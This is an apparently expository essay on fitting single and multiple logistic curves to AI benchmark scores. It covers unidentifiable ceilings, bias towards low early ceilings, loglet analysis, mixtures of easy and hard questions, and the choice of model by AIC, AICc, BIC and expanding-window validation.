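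Forecasters usually have to choose earlier than that. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 curves from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when growth peaks. In tests on simulated data, they could identify a plausible class more easily than the best curve. They suggested averaging the forecasts of several curves, which tended to do better than the individual forecasts. For a benchmark, that might mean averaging a logistic and a Gompertz forecast with the same fixed ceiling.

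### Why early scores do not determine the ceiling

While scores are far below the ceiling, the logistic curve is almost exponential:

y(t) ≈ L · exp(−k · t0) · exp(k · t)

Early in the curve, the ceiling L and the midpoint t0 affect scores only through the product L · exp(−k · t0), where k is the growth rate. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by (ln 2)/k leaves this product unchanged. With a growth rate of 2 per year, that shift is only about four months. Early scores therefore determine the growth rate and the product, but they cannot distinguish a low, near ceiling from a higher, more distant one.

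The three curves below all pass through 4.7% after half a year and 11.9% after one year:

| Years | Ceiling 50% | Ceiling 70% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 1.25 | 17.6% | 18.0% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 36.8% | 43.5% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 48.1% | 65.0% | 88.1% |

The three curves have growth rates of 2.19, 2.08 and 2.00, which differ by less than 10%, although the highest ceiling is twice the lowest. For the first 15 months the curves stay within 0.7 points of one another, well inside the error of a typical benchmark score. Two years later they are up to 40 points apart.

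Sandberg and colleagues cite a formal version of this result by Daly and colleagues, who calculated how strongly a growth curve responds to each of its parameters at different times. Early measurements were sensitive to the growth rate but hardly at all to the ceiling. After the midpoint, this reversed.

More precise early scores would help identify the ceiling only if the true process were exactly logistic. In the logistic equation, a damping factor of 1 − y/L slows growth steadily as y rises. Sandberg and colleagues also consider damping that has no effect until the curve reaches half its ceiling. Growth is purely exponential until then, so curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical at first, and even unlimited perfect measurements from that early period could not distinguish them.

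Even after a curve reaches its midpoint, its ceiling remains uncertain. The same paper plots four curves that are identical up to a level of 0.5, where growth is fastest, and then differ only in how strongly damping increases. Their ceilings work out to 1, 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67. Scores on four benchmarks could likewise follow the same path up to 50% and then level off anywhere between 67% and 100%.

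This could happen if a test mixes two kinds of task. Sandberg and colleagues simulated epidemics in which 10% of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation time. Two epidemics with very different settings had the same case numbers for 18 days, then diverged sharply. Similarly, early benchmark scores come mostly from the easier tasks, so we may learn little from them about how hard the others are.

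They also tested how well a forecaster could do when the true curve is logistic. They used a curve with a ceiling of 1 and a growth rate of 1, and took five evenly spaced points before the midpoint, where its values are roughly 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.27. To each value they added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is at least as large as the first three values. They then estimated the ceiling, and repeated the experiment 500 times.

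When Sandberg and colleagues fitted a logistic curve without knowing the growth rate, their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they supplied the true growth rate, the estimates averaged 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19. They conclude that knowing more about the underlying process gives better estimates.

Their numbers support this only in part. Knowing the growth rate removed most of the bias but also made the estimates more scattered. If the standard deviations describe the spread across runs, the typical error of a single estimate was about the same in both cases, at 0.18 and 0.19. The method also started by assuming that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The average of that range is 1, the true ceiling, so even a method that ignored the data would have looked accurate on average.

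### Fits that level off too soon

Early fits tend to underestimate the ceiling. In the opening example, a curve fitted to the first four models with the ceiling free puts the ceiling at about 64%. It predicts scores of 57% and 62% for the next two models, which scored 71% and 83%. The 95% profile-likelihood interval for the ceiling runs from about 48% to beyond 200%, so a forecaster could have seen that the estimate was very uncertain.

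Modis, who had fitted logistic curves for 22 years, found that fitting programs generally flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow, and that noisier data make this worse. Sandberg and colleagues saw the same bias in a simulated epidemic. As they moved the forecasting date forward, the fitted midpoint stayed close to that date until the epidemic reached its real midpoint. A midpoint close to the forecasting date implies a ceiling of about twice the current level.

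In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production continued to rise. A paper from July 2020 used a logistic model to predict a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but within about a year the count was at least ten times as high. These failed forecasts are a reason for caution about any midpoint that falls close to the latest data, including the one Ge and colleagues found when they fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons. Such a midpoint may still be correct, since some forecasters really are near one.

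Modis compensates by fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent points more weight. This remedy is rough, because the highest of several estimates could just as easily be too high, and Modis leaves the limits to the forecaster's judgement. Even with this correction, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years.

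That error was within the range he expected. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) used about 35,000 fits on simulated data to measure the uncertainty of such curves. Its rule of thumb is that the error in the ceiling will be below 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. Modis later gave the confidence level as 95%. At either level, a 20% error means that an estimated ceiling of 85% has a range from 68% to 102%, which covers almost every ceiling a forecaster might seriously consider.

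The rule is also hard to apply before the ceiling is known, because underestimating the ceiling makes the data look more complete than they are. After four models, the example series had reached 45%, which is 70% of the fitted ceiling of 64% but only 47% of the true ceiling of 95%. The series therefore seems to satisfy the rule easily when it actually falls just short.

### When the ceiling is known

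Percentage benchmarks have an advantage over epidemics and oil fields, because a forecaster can often estimate the ceiling without using the trend at all. Refitting the first four scores with the ceiling fixed at 95% changes the forecast considerably:

| | Ceiling free | Ceiling fixed at 95% | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares, first four models | 7.4 | 11.4 | |
| Forecast for fifth model | 57% | 66% | 71% |
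| Forecast for sixth model | 62% | 81% | 83% |

The curve with the free ceiling fits the first four scores better but predicts the next two much worse, because the extra parameter has mostly fitted noise.

A free ceiling can also conflict with what is known about the test. To estimate the share of faulty tasks on four benchmarks from the level where scores stopped rising, one forecaster fitted logistic curves and cumulative normal curves, which have a similar S-shape. All the curves levelled off below 80%, which would mean more than a fifth of the tasks were unsolvable. The forecaster rejected this as far too high and suspected that a recent slowdown in progress had pulled the curves down. The usual bias towards low ceilings could have had the same effect.

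By one estimate, 5% to 10% of the tasks in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified are faulty. Models have since scored 93.9% on it. Developers are now switching to a harder test because leading models are close to the limit on this one, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, a note from the Center for AI Safety.

A forecaster who isn't sure of the ceiling can fit the curve with two or three plausible values, such as 90%, 95% and 100%, and report all the results. Early in the series, these fits will give similar forecasts for the next year. Once scores pass about 80%, the exact ceiling becomes important, and checking the benchmark's questions gives more useful evidence about it than running another fit.

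Fixing the ceiling still leaves the timing uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule of thumb from COVID-19 research that logistic forecasts become reliable once the curve passes a third of its ceiling. They would trust this rule only if the ceiling comes from independent evidence, and even then the forecaster may need to know whether the curve is symmetric. They mainly advise using as much knowledge of the underlying process as possible.

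For AI benchmarks, some of that knowledge can come from other tests. Pimpale and colleagues compared two ways of forecasting a benchmark score from a model's release date, with the ceiling fixed in both. The direct way was to fit a logistic curve to the scores over time. The other was to fit a straight line to a general measure of capability over time, and then a logistic curve relating capability to the benchmark score. They fitted the capability-to-score curve to all available models, so it did not depend on just the few with record scores.

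They tested both on 38 models and six benchmarks by predicting later scores from earlier ones. For frontier models, the direct forecasts had a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. The error fell to 9.5 points when they measured capability by Elo ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and to 8.2 points when they used a summary of scores on many benchmarks. The exact figures are uncertain because the test included few frontier models, but we would expect this improvement if the main weakness of a direct fit is a lack of data.

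If there is no independent estimate of the ceiling, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the midpoint as a lower bound. This is reasonable if damping is weak at first and strengthens as the level rises. If growth meets strong resistance from the start, they recommend treating the estimate as an upper bound instead. Similarly, they say that a fitted midpoint close to the present shows only that the real midpoint may not have arrived yet.

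## Fitting two or more logistic curves

A single logistic curve speeds up once and slows down once. If scores slow down and then speed up again, no choice of ceiling, growth rate and midpoint will reproduce them. The usual remedy is to add a second logistic curve to the first:

y(t) = L1 / (1 + exp(−k1(t − t1))) + L2 / (1 + exp(−k2(t − t2)))

This double logistic has six parameters. Each term is one wave with its own height L, growth rate k and midpoint t, and the whole curve levels off at L1 + L2. A multiple-choice test also needs a floor, which makes a seventh parameter unless the forecaster fixes it at the guessing rate. The general sum of m waves is

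y(t) = Σ Li / (1 + exp(−ki(t − ti))), for i = 1 to m

and has 3m parameters. Some forecasters multiply logistic curves instead of adding them, as in the 2026 dispute over AI time horizons.

*Bi-logistic growth* (Meyer, 1994) presented a model with two logistic curves for systems that grow in two logistic phases, either in sequence or overlapping. In 1999 Meyer, Yung and Ausubel described a version for any number of curves and called it loglet analysis, from "logistic" and "wavelet".

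### Fitting the waves

Loglet analysis fits one logistic curve, subtracts it from the data, fits the next curve to the remainder, and then refits all the curves together. Suppose the record scores on a benchmark in six successive years are 5.5%, 25.1%, 45.3%, 54.7%, 74.9% and 94.5%. The best single logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% misses every score by 3 to 6 points. It is too high for the first score, too low for the next two, too high for the two after that, and too low for the last.

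The first three scores look like a complete wave, and a logistic curve through them levels off at 51%. Subtracting this curve from the last three scores leaves 4.3, 23.8 and 43.3 points, and a second logistic curve fits these remainders. The forecaster then uses both curves as starting values for a joint fit:

| | One wave at a time | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|
| Height of first wave | 51% | 50% |
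| Height of second wave | 48% | 50% |
| Growth rate of first wave | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Growth rate of second wave | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Midpoints, in years | 1.0 and 4.0 | 1.0 and 4.0 |

The joint fit matters because the second wave had already begun when the first was levelling off. When the curves were fitted separately, the first curve absorbed the start of the second wave, which made the first wave slightly too tall and the second too short and too steep. This error grows as the waves overlap more. The joint fit matches all six scores exactly, but six parameters can usually do that, so the match is weak evidence that there were two waves.

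With more waves, automating the choice of starting values helps. In *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) fitted sums of logistic curves to the logarithm of the number of transistors per square millimetre on the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013. Their program searched for a steep rise followed by several flat years. It took the starting ceiling from the end of each interval and the starting growth rate from the slope before the inflection point. They used logarithms because each wave multiplied density about tenfold, so the latest values would otherwise have dominated the fit.

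Poor starting values can make a fit fail even when there is plenty of data. In *Multiple logistic curves*, a message to a mailing list for R users, Bebber describes trying to fit a sum of two logistic curves to 200 simulated points. The points were generated from such a sum plus a little noise, but R stopped with an error, probably because the starting growth rate for the first curve was a sixth of the true one.

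In *Mono and Polyauxic Growth Kinetic Models*, a guide to fitting several waves of microbial growth, Mockaitis (2025) warns that the parameters of overlapping waves are highly correlated, so different starting values can lead to very different fits. Making one wave a little taller and the next a little shorter may hardly change the total. Mockaitis recommends a global search, which tests many candidate solutions across the possible parameter values at once, followed by a local search that refines the best one. A simpler method for benchmark scores is to run a local search from a hundred or more random starting points and keep the best result.

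The search also needs constraints. Swapping the two waves leaves the sum unchanged, so the forecaster should require t1 to come before t2. Otherwise, two runs may find the same curve but label the waves in opposite order. The heights should be positive, since a negative wave could make the fitted curve fall, and a running maximum never falls. Mockaitis ensures this by giving each wave a positive share of a common total, with shares that add up to one. If the forecaster knows the benchmark's ceiling, this leaves five parameters to estimate: the two growth rates, the two midpoints and the first wave's share.

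These constraints do not prevent every bad fit. The search may fail to converge, the two midpoints may end up almost on the same date, or the second height or growth rate may reach the limit of its permitted range. If different starting points give different waves with almost the same misfit, the data are not enough to choose between them. Marchetti and colleagues had this problem when they fitted four waves to the population of the United States. The fit was "not bad", but they found equally good alternatives.

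Another warning sign is a wave that rests on one or two points. If the record jumps from 45% to 60% between two releases, with little change before or after, the best-fitting second wave may be nearly vertical, and any midpoint between the two release dates fits equally well. One can check for this by subtracting the other waves from the data, dividing the remainder by the height of the wave in question, and plotting the log-odds of the result. The points should lie close to a straight line, and several should fall between 10% and 90% of the wave's height.

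### When two waves are visible

Two waves can follow each other so closely that the growth rate never dips between them. The growth rate of a single logistic curve, plotted over time, is bell-shaped. It curves downwards near its peak and upwards farther out, and the change happens ln(2 + √3)/k, or about 1.32/k, on either side of the peak.

If two waves have the same height and growth rate, their hills are mirror images around the date halfway between the midpoints. On that date one hill falls as fast as the other rises, so their total is level. The total has a valley there only if both hills curve upwards, which requires the halfway date to be more than 1.32/k from each peak. Growth therefore has two peaks only if the midpoints are more than about 2.63/k apart, which is about 60% of the time one wave takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its height.

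*Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) applies the same argument to two bell curves. In American survey data on people in their twenties, the average heights of men and women differed by only 5.2 inches, and the combined distribution calculated from these figures had one peak, although textbooks often give the combined heights of men and women as an example of a distribution with two. Two peaks would have required a difference of about 6.1 inches.

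Waves of unequal height must be further apart. The table gives the requirement for two waves with the same growth rate k:

| Gap between midpoints | Gap if k is 2 per year | Dip in growth between equal waves | Largest height ratio with two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/k | 1.5 years | 2% | 1.1 |
| 4/k | 2 years | 22% | 2.3 |
| 5/k | 2.5 years | 45% | 5.8 |
| 6/k | 3 years | 64% | 15 |

The dip in growth between two waves can be too small to detect. For example, if two waves each add 50 points, with a growth rate of 2 per year and midpoints two years apart, growth falls from about 27 points a year at the peaks to 21 in between. If models come out every six months, the dip reduces the gain from one model to the next by about 3 points, which is roughly the random error in the difference between two scores when each has an error of 2 points.

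Small samples can also produce a second peak by chance. Schilling and his co-authors reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height. The students form clear peaks at two heights, although all of them were men.

A forecaster can still fit two waves where growth has only one peak, but the second wave then depends on the exact shape of the curve. Marchetti and colleagues fitted two waves to the ages at which Canadian men became fathers. Each wave took 12 years to climb from 10% to 90%, and the midpoints were at ages 28 and 39. When midpoints are 11 years apart, or about 4/k, growth has a second peak only if the taller wave is less than about 2.4 times the height of the other. The second wave was only about a tenth as tall as the first, so the fitted curve has a single peak with a long tail of older fathers. The researchers suggest remarriage after divorce as the cause, which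 may well explain the tail, but a single asymmetric curve might describe it too.

### Dating the start of the second wave

By the second midpoint, t2, half of the second wave's rise is already over. A more useful starting date is the point at which the wave reaches 10% of its height:

start of second wave ≈ t2 − 2.2/k2

If a wave with a growth rate of 2 per year reached its 10% point on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its midpoint would be in early January 2024. Looking for a midpoint in the month of the release would therefore be the wrong test of whether the release started a new wave.

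The start is also less certain than the midpoint, because it depends on the growth rate as well. If the true rate were 1.5 per year instead of 2, the same midpoint would imply a start more than four months earlier.

A logistic curve is above zero at every date, so it has no start date, and the 10% threshold is a convention. The second wave of Japan's population growth, with its midpoint in 1950, reached 1% of its height around 1851, before the country's rapid adoption of Western technology, and 10% around 1902, decades after that adoption began.

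Comparing a wave's start date with the date of its proposed cause can show whether the cause fits. Burg and Ausubel fitted six waves to chip density and linked them to particular inventions. They tied the fifth wave to Intel's 80486 processor, which came out in 1989. But that wave has a midpoint in 1999 and took 4.9 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its total rise, so it reached 10% in about 1996. The fourth wave reached 10% in about 1988, so it matches the processor's release much better.

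### Two reasons for a double shape

The most obvious explanation for a double curve is that there were two waves of progress. One method improves until it nears its limits, and then a new method takes over. *The real cost of sequencing*, an article on computing in genetics, attributes Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to a series of innovations, each with its own S-curve.

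The other explanation needs no change in the pace of progress. Suppose that a share w of a benchmark's questions have difficulty D1 and the rest have a higher difficulty D2. As before, capability at time t is a + b · t, and α is the slope that relates capability to the score. Each group of questions then produces its own logistic curve, and the total score is

y(t) = w / (1 + exp(−αb(t − t1))) + (1 − w) / (1 + exp(−αb(t − t2)))

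where t1 = (D1 − a)/b and t2 = (D2 − a)/b. This is a double logistic. Its two waves have the same growth rate, and their heights are the shares of easy and hard questions.

The six scores fitted earlier came from exactly this kind of test. Half of the questions had a difficulty of 136 and half a difficulty of 178, with a slope of 0.15. Capability rose by 14 points every year:

| Year | Capability | Easy half | Hard half | Total score | Gain since previous year |
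|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122 | 10.9% | 0.0% | 5.5% | |
| 1 | 136 | 50.0% | 0.2% | 25.1% | 19.6 points |
| 2 | 150 | 89.1% | 1.5% | 45.3% | 20.2 points |
| 3 | 164 | 98.5% | 10.9% | 54.7% | 9.4 points |
| 4 | 178 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 74.9% | 20.2 points |
| 5 | 192 | 100.0% | 89.1% | 94.5% | 19.6 points |

In the third year the models could answer almost all the easy questions but still only a few of the hard ones. Someone who saw only the total score might conclude that AI progress stalled that year and that a breakthrough later revived it.

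For equal groups of questions, the visibility condition becomes

D2 − D1 > 2.63/α

Because the speed of progress, b, cancels out, whether steady progress produces a visible pause on such a test depends only on the test. With a slope of 0.15, the two groups must differ in difficulty by about 18 points for the pause to be visible, or 15 months of progress at 14 points a year.

A smooth S-curve does not prove that a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a mixture of easier and harder questions may produce one too. In *Growth Curves for a Mixture of Two Subpopulations*, Normand and Remin simulated growth curves for mixed populations and found that some were practically indistinguishable from the curve of a single population. They also found that a small change in one group's growth could sometimes change the combined curve a great deal.

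The best way to tell the two explanations apart is to score the easy and hard questions separately. If each group follows a single logistic curve, the pause in the total came from mixing easy and hard questions. Agronomists did something similar with rice, which grows more slowly around flowering. They fitted one logistic curve to the leaves and stems and another to the grain-bearing head, and the sum of the two reproduced the slowdown.

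If only the total scores are available, the forecaster can plot them against a capability index that excludes the benchmark, instead of against the date. The two steps remain in this plot if the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions with a gap in difficulty between them, but a plateau caused by a real pause in progress disappears, because capability pauses along with the score.

Other benchmarks can also help distinguish a real pause in progress from one caused by a gap in difficulty between a test's easy and hard questions. A real pause should appear at about the same time on every benchmark that is not at its floor or ceiling. Pauses caused by difficulty gaps should fall on different dates, since each test has its gap in a different place. Growth rates are weaker evidence, because a steeper second curve could mean either that progress sped up or that the hard questions are more alike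 in difficulty than the easy ones.

### How good fits can mislead

A third possibility is that the data contain one asymmetric S-curve and the extra waves only correct its shape. *Approximation of the Gompertz function with a multilogistic function* (Rządkowski, 2024) demonstrates this with a single, noise-free Gompertz curve that levels off at 100,000 and grows fastest at time 50.

The first logistic curve had a height of 87,959 and a midpoint at time 50. After subtracting it, Rządkowski found two more logistic curves in the remainder, one with a height of −10,910 and a midpoint at 34, the other with a height of 21,698 and a midpoint at 66. The sum of the three differed from the Gompertz curve by up to 1,808. Refitting all three together reduced the largest error to 525, about half a percent of the ceiling, with an R² of 0.999985.

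Rządkowski then suggested that the three waves could describe a new product entering a market. The first wave would be the product's spread in favourable conditions, the negative wave would be resistance from competitors, and the last would be a boost once that resistance was overcome. This interpretation may fit a real market, but the near-perfect fit is not evidence for it, because the waves came from approximating one smooth curve with another. Requiring positive heights would have ruled out the negative wave but not the last one.

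The same example shows that a close fit to the level can give the wrong growth rate. At time 30, the Gompertz curve rises by 46 per unit of time and the fitted sum by 80. At time 25, the sum is falling, which a Gompertz curve never does. Growth is so small this early that errors in the level that are tiny compared with 100,000 can still be large errors in growth. This matters for benchmarks because claims about speed-ups and slowdowns are claims about growth rates.

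A sum of two logistic curves can follow a child's height closely and still give the wrong growth rate. Adding a third curve may improve the fit even if the three curves make no biological sense.

Burg and Ausubel fitted chip density with two waves, which had midpoints in 1979 and 2008, and with six, which had midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. The six-wave curve ranked higher even after a penalty for its extra parameters, but it used 18 parameters for at most 55 yearly values. They also chose starting values by looking specifically for rises followed by flat years. The inventions they cite make the waves more plausible, but the field has so many inventions that one can usually be found to match any date.

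### Three waves of AI development

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied the sum of logistic curves to the history of AI. Their main data were the cumulative number of well-known AI systems, with 60 yearly values between 1950 and 2023. They fitted three waves to the total:

| Wave | Height, in systems | Midpoint | Climb from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
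| First | 15 | 1957 | 10 years |
| Second | 63 | 1993 | 32 years |
| Third | 1,665 | mid-2024 | 19 years |

They concluded that the current wave, based on deep learning, was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation started a new one. They therefore thought a technological singularity, in which AI improves itself at a runaway pace, was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

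The fit does support the more modest conclusion that the number of well-known systems did not follow a single logistic curve from 1950 onwards. The three-wave curve had a typical error of about 4 systems, compared with about 21 for a single curve.

The forecast is much weaker, because the third midpoint lies beyond the end of the data. By 2023 the third wave had reached only 42% of its fitted height, so the data contain no slowdown from which to estimate the ceiling. Logistic fits made early in a curve tend to put the midpoint close to the present, as in the simulated epidemics of Sandberg and colleagues. The dates for the end of the wave come from the same fit, in which the third curve passes 92% of its height in 2035 and 97% in 2040.

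Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from academia, industry and collaborations between the two. In 2023 these three curves add up to about 768 systems, almost the same as the 771 given by the curve for the total. But the three curves level off at a combined 1,255 systems, while the curve for the total levels off at about 1,743. Their combined growth peaks in the first half of 2022, two years earlier than in the fit to the total. The estimated final level and peak date therefore depend heavily on whether one fits the total or its parts.

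Some of the smaller waves are unconvincing. The first industry wave has a height of 24 systems and lasts from 1950 to 2046 by the study's definition of duration. The first collaboration wave amounts to fewer than four systems.

The log-periodic power law, a formula from research on financial bubbles in which growth oscillates and speeds up towards a critical date, fitted the total almost as well as the three waves. On AIC, a score that penalizes extra parameters and is better when lower, it got 168.9, against 168.6 for the three waves and 444 for the exponential curve. The comparison is evidence against simple exponential growth, but it hardly distinguishes a curve that levels off from one that speeds up towards a critical date.

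As a further check, Jin and colleagues fitted single logistic curves to the cumulative number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023. The midpoint for all papers combined was late 2024. They took this as confirmation, but both series end in 2023 and both midpoints fall just after that, so the two fits could easily share a bias. The midpoints for individual fields ranged from 2018 for data structures and algorithms to 2026 for human-computer interaction.

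Even a correct forecast of these counts would be of little use for predicting how capable AI will become. A count weights minor and major systems equally, and developers can release fewer systems while making each a bigger improvement on the last. Epoch AI's capability index, for instance, kept rising in a straight line after September 2024, through the period when the study predicted that growth in the number of systems would pass its peak.

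## Deciding how many curves the data can support

Three S-curves fitted the count of well-known AI systems much better than one, and six fitted chip density better than two. Neither result is surprising, because adding a curve can never make the best fit worse. A forecaster deciding whether to add a curve needs to know how much the fit would have improved if the curve described nothing real.

### Why another curve always fits better

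A double logistic becomes a single logistic when its second wave's height is zero, so the best double logistic fits the data at least as closely as the best single one.

Suppose that 15 frontier scores follow one logistic curve plus independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the error variance is 4. If extra parameters behave like terms in an ordinary regression, each one lowers the expected sum of squared errors by 4, simply by matching noise. Each also raises by 4 the expected error on fresh scores from the same dates:

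| Logistic curves | Parameters | Expected squared error, fitted scores | Expected squared error, fresh scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 48 | 72 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 84 |
| 3 | 9 | 24 | 96 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 108 |

The four-curve fit has a quarter of the single curve's error on the data used for fitting, but its prediction error is 50% larger. Each additional parameter widens the gap between the last two columns by twice the error variance, so a fair comparison has to add that amount to the fitting error for every parameter.

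### AIC, AICc and BIC

The Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike turned this idea into a general score in the 1970s. For a least-squares fit with normally distributed errors, let n be the number of scores, S the sum of squared residuals and K the number of estimated parameters. Akaike's information criterion is then

AIC = n · ln(S/n) + 2K

The first term measures misfit and the second is the penalty. A lower AIC is better. The correction for small samples gives

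AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1) / (n − K − 1)

and the Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, uses a different penalty:

BIC = n · ln(S/n) + K · ln(n)

Burnham and Anderson (2004) point out in *Multimodel Inference* that the parameter count K must include the error variance, since the fit estimates that too. A single logistic curve therefore has K = 4 and a double logistic has K = 7. Counting the variance adds 2 to every AIC, so the ranking by AIC stays the same. It can change the ranking by AICc, because the AICc correction grows at an increasing rate as K approaches n.

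Burnham and Anderson advise using AICc unless n is more than about 40 times the largest K. For a double logistic, that threshold is about 280 scores, far more than any frontier series has.

Only differences in AIC between models are meaningful. As a rough guide, Burnham and Anderson say that a model within 2 points of the best has substantial support, one 4 to 7 points behind has considerably less, and one more than 10 points behind has essentially none. The models must also be fitted to the same data on the same scale, so a forecaster cannot compare the AIC of a curve fitted to percentages with that of a line fitted to their log-odds. Ge and colleagues give a similar warning about two of their curves for METR's time horizons, which they fitted by minimizing different quantities.

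### One to four curves through 15 points

With 15 frontier points, the AICc penalty is 12 for a single logistic curve and 30 for a double one. AICc therefore favors the double curve only if 15 · ln(S1/S2) > 18, where S1 and S2 are the residual sums of squares for the single and double fits. This requires S1/S2 to exceed exp(1.2), or about 3.3. Under BIC, the penalties are 10.8 and 19.0, so the ratio only has to exceed about 1.7.

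| Logistic curves | K | Required cut in squared error, AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1.5-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 3 | 10 | 2.2-fold | 67-fold | 3.0-fold |
| 4 | 13 | 3.3-fold | 88 billion-fold | 5.1-fold |

All the ratios are relative to the single curve. If the single curve's typical residual is 4 points, a double logistic would have to reduce it to 2.2 points to have the lower AICc, and to about 3 points to have the lower BIC.

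With four curves, AICc is barely defined, because its denominator, n − K − 1, is 1. With one score fewer, it would be zero. Meredith's *AICc*, a help page for the statistical language R, sets the result to infinity when the denominator is zero or negative. BIC has no such safeguard. It would favour a curve with 12 shape parameters through 15 points if that cut the squared error fivefold, and noise alone can produce a cut that large.

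On short series, AICc is stricter than BIC, despite BIC's reputation as the stricter criterion. For one curve against two, BIC is stricter only from 28 points. Below that, the reduction in the residual sum of squares needed for AICc to favor two curves rises steeply, from 1.9-fold at 20 points to 11-fold at 12 and about 220-fold at 10.

If the three extra parameters behaved like ordinary regression terms, a needless second wave would pass these thresholds through noise alone about 29% of the time on AIC, 16% on BIC and 1% on AICc. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) shows that AIC favours a model with one irrelevant parameter about 16% of the time, however large the sample.

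The test is easier to pass if the ceiling is known. Fixing the final level of both curves lowers K to 3 for the single logistic and 6 for the double, and the reduction in squared error that AICc requires drops from 3.3-fold to 2.6-fold. The value of n must be the number of separate records, because inflating it makes the test too easy to pass. Epoch AI's daily series turned 19 records into about 1,200 values, and with n = 1,200 a double logistic would have the lower AICc even if it cut the squared error by only 0.5%.

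### Krakauer's five benchmarks

Krakauer used plain AIC to choose between a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line for five frontier series. Both S-curves had four parameters and the line had two. The table gives Krakauer's AIC for the better S-curve and for the line, followed by the corresponding AICc with the variance counted (K = 5 for the S-curves and 3 for the line):

| Benchmark | Points | S-curve, AIC | Line, AIC | S-curve, AICc | Line, AICc |
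|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 85.9 | 35.0 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 43.5 | 59.3 | 47.5 |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 36.0 | 63.5 | 40.8 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 49.7 | 41.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 29.6 | 46.7 | 35.6 |

An S-curve ranks first for MMLU, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond on plain AIC, but the straight line ranks first for all five benchmarks with the small-sample correction. If Krakauer's values leave out the variance, every entry on the right rises by 2 and the gaps stay the same.

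The plain AICs were less decisive than the rankings suggest. Burnham and Anderson give each model a weight proportional to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the difference between its AIC and the lowest AIC. For MMLU the weights are 40% for the logistic curve, 36% for the Gompertz curve and 23% for the line, so AIC hardly separates them. GPQA Diamond is the only benchmark for which the line has almost no weight. BIC gives the same five winners as AIC, because ln(n) is close to 2 for series this short.

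The corrected scores reflect how little data there is, and they don't establish that progress on these benchmarks was linear. A straight line with a positive slope must eventually pass 100%, which no benchmark score can do. With seven points, a four-parameter S-curve would have to cut the line's squared error about 3,000-fold to get a better corrected score, so the line was almost certain to win on MMLU whatever the benchmark scores were. On GPQA Diamond, the logistic curve needed a 33-fold reduction and achieved about 8-fold, which is a large improvement by any ordinary standard.

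The GPQA Diamond result also depends on whether the forecaster counts the variance as a parameter in K. If it is left out, the corrected scores are 30.0 for the logistic curve and 32.0 for the line, so the logistic curve is again preferred. The line is still preferred on the other four benchmarks. Because the GPQA Diamond ranking changes with this one choice, it is weak evidence for either model.

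Outside knowledge is a better basis for choosing between the line and the logistic curve. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so the forecaster can fix the floor at 25%, and can set the ceiling from a review of the questions. The logistic curve then has two free parameters, the same as the line, so their penalties are equal. The logistic curve would be preferred unless fixing those two values increased its squared error by a factor of more than about eight.

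The entry for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, points to a fitting problem. A logistic curve with a free floor and ceiling can approximate a straight line arbitrarily closely, so its best fit should be no worse than the line's. Its AIC should then be at most 4 higher, the penalty for two extra parameters, but it is 7.5 higher. Either the search stopped too early or a limit on one of the parameters kept it from reaching the best curve.

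### Testing curves on later scores

AIC and related criteria estimate how well a curve would predict new data, while expanding-window validation measures this directly. The forecaster fits each candidate curve to the scores up to some date, predicts the later ones and records the errors, then repeats the process with later cutoff dates. The forecaster then chooses the curve with the smallest average error. This method needs no separate penalty for extra parameters, because a curve that has fitted noise will tend to predict the later scores poorly.

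The order of the data matters here. Nguyen and Fithian used ordinary cross-validation to compare statistical models of METR's data, splitting the data into five parts and predicting each part from the other four. This suits their question, which is how an AI performs on unseen tasks. With a benchmark history, the same method would let the forecaster use 2026 scores to "predict" 2025 scores, which is much easier than forecasting because it only fills a gap.

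Nguyen and Fithian's results show that using fewer parameters can improve predictions. METR's original method gives each AI its own slope relating success to task length. A version with one slope shared by all 26 AIs predicted better on 11 of 12 measures. METR had also tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each AI, which did not beat the shared slope, but Nguyen and Fithian's single curve for all the AIs did.

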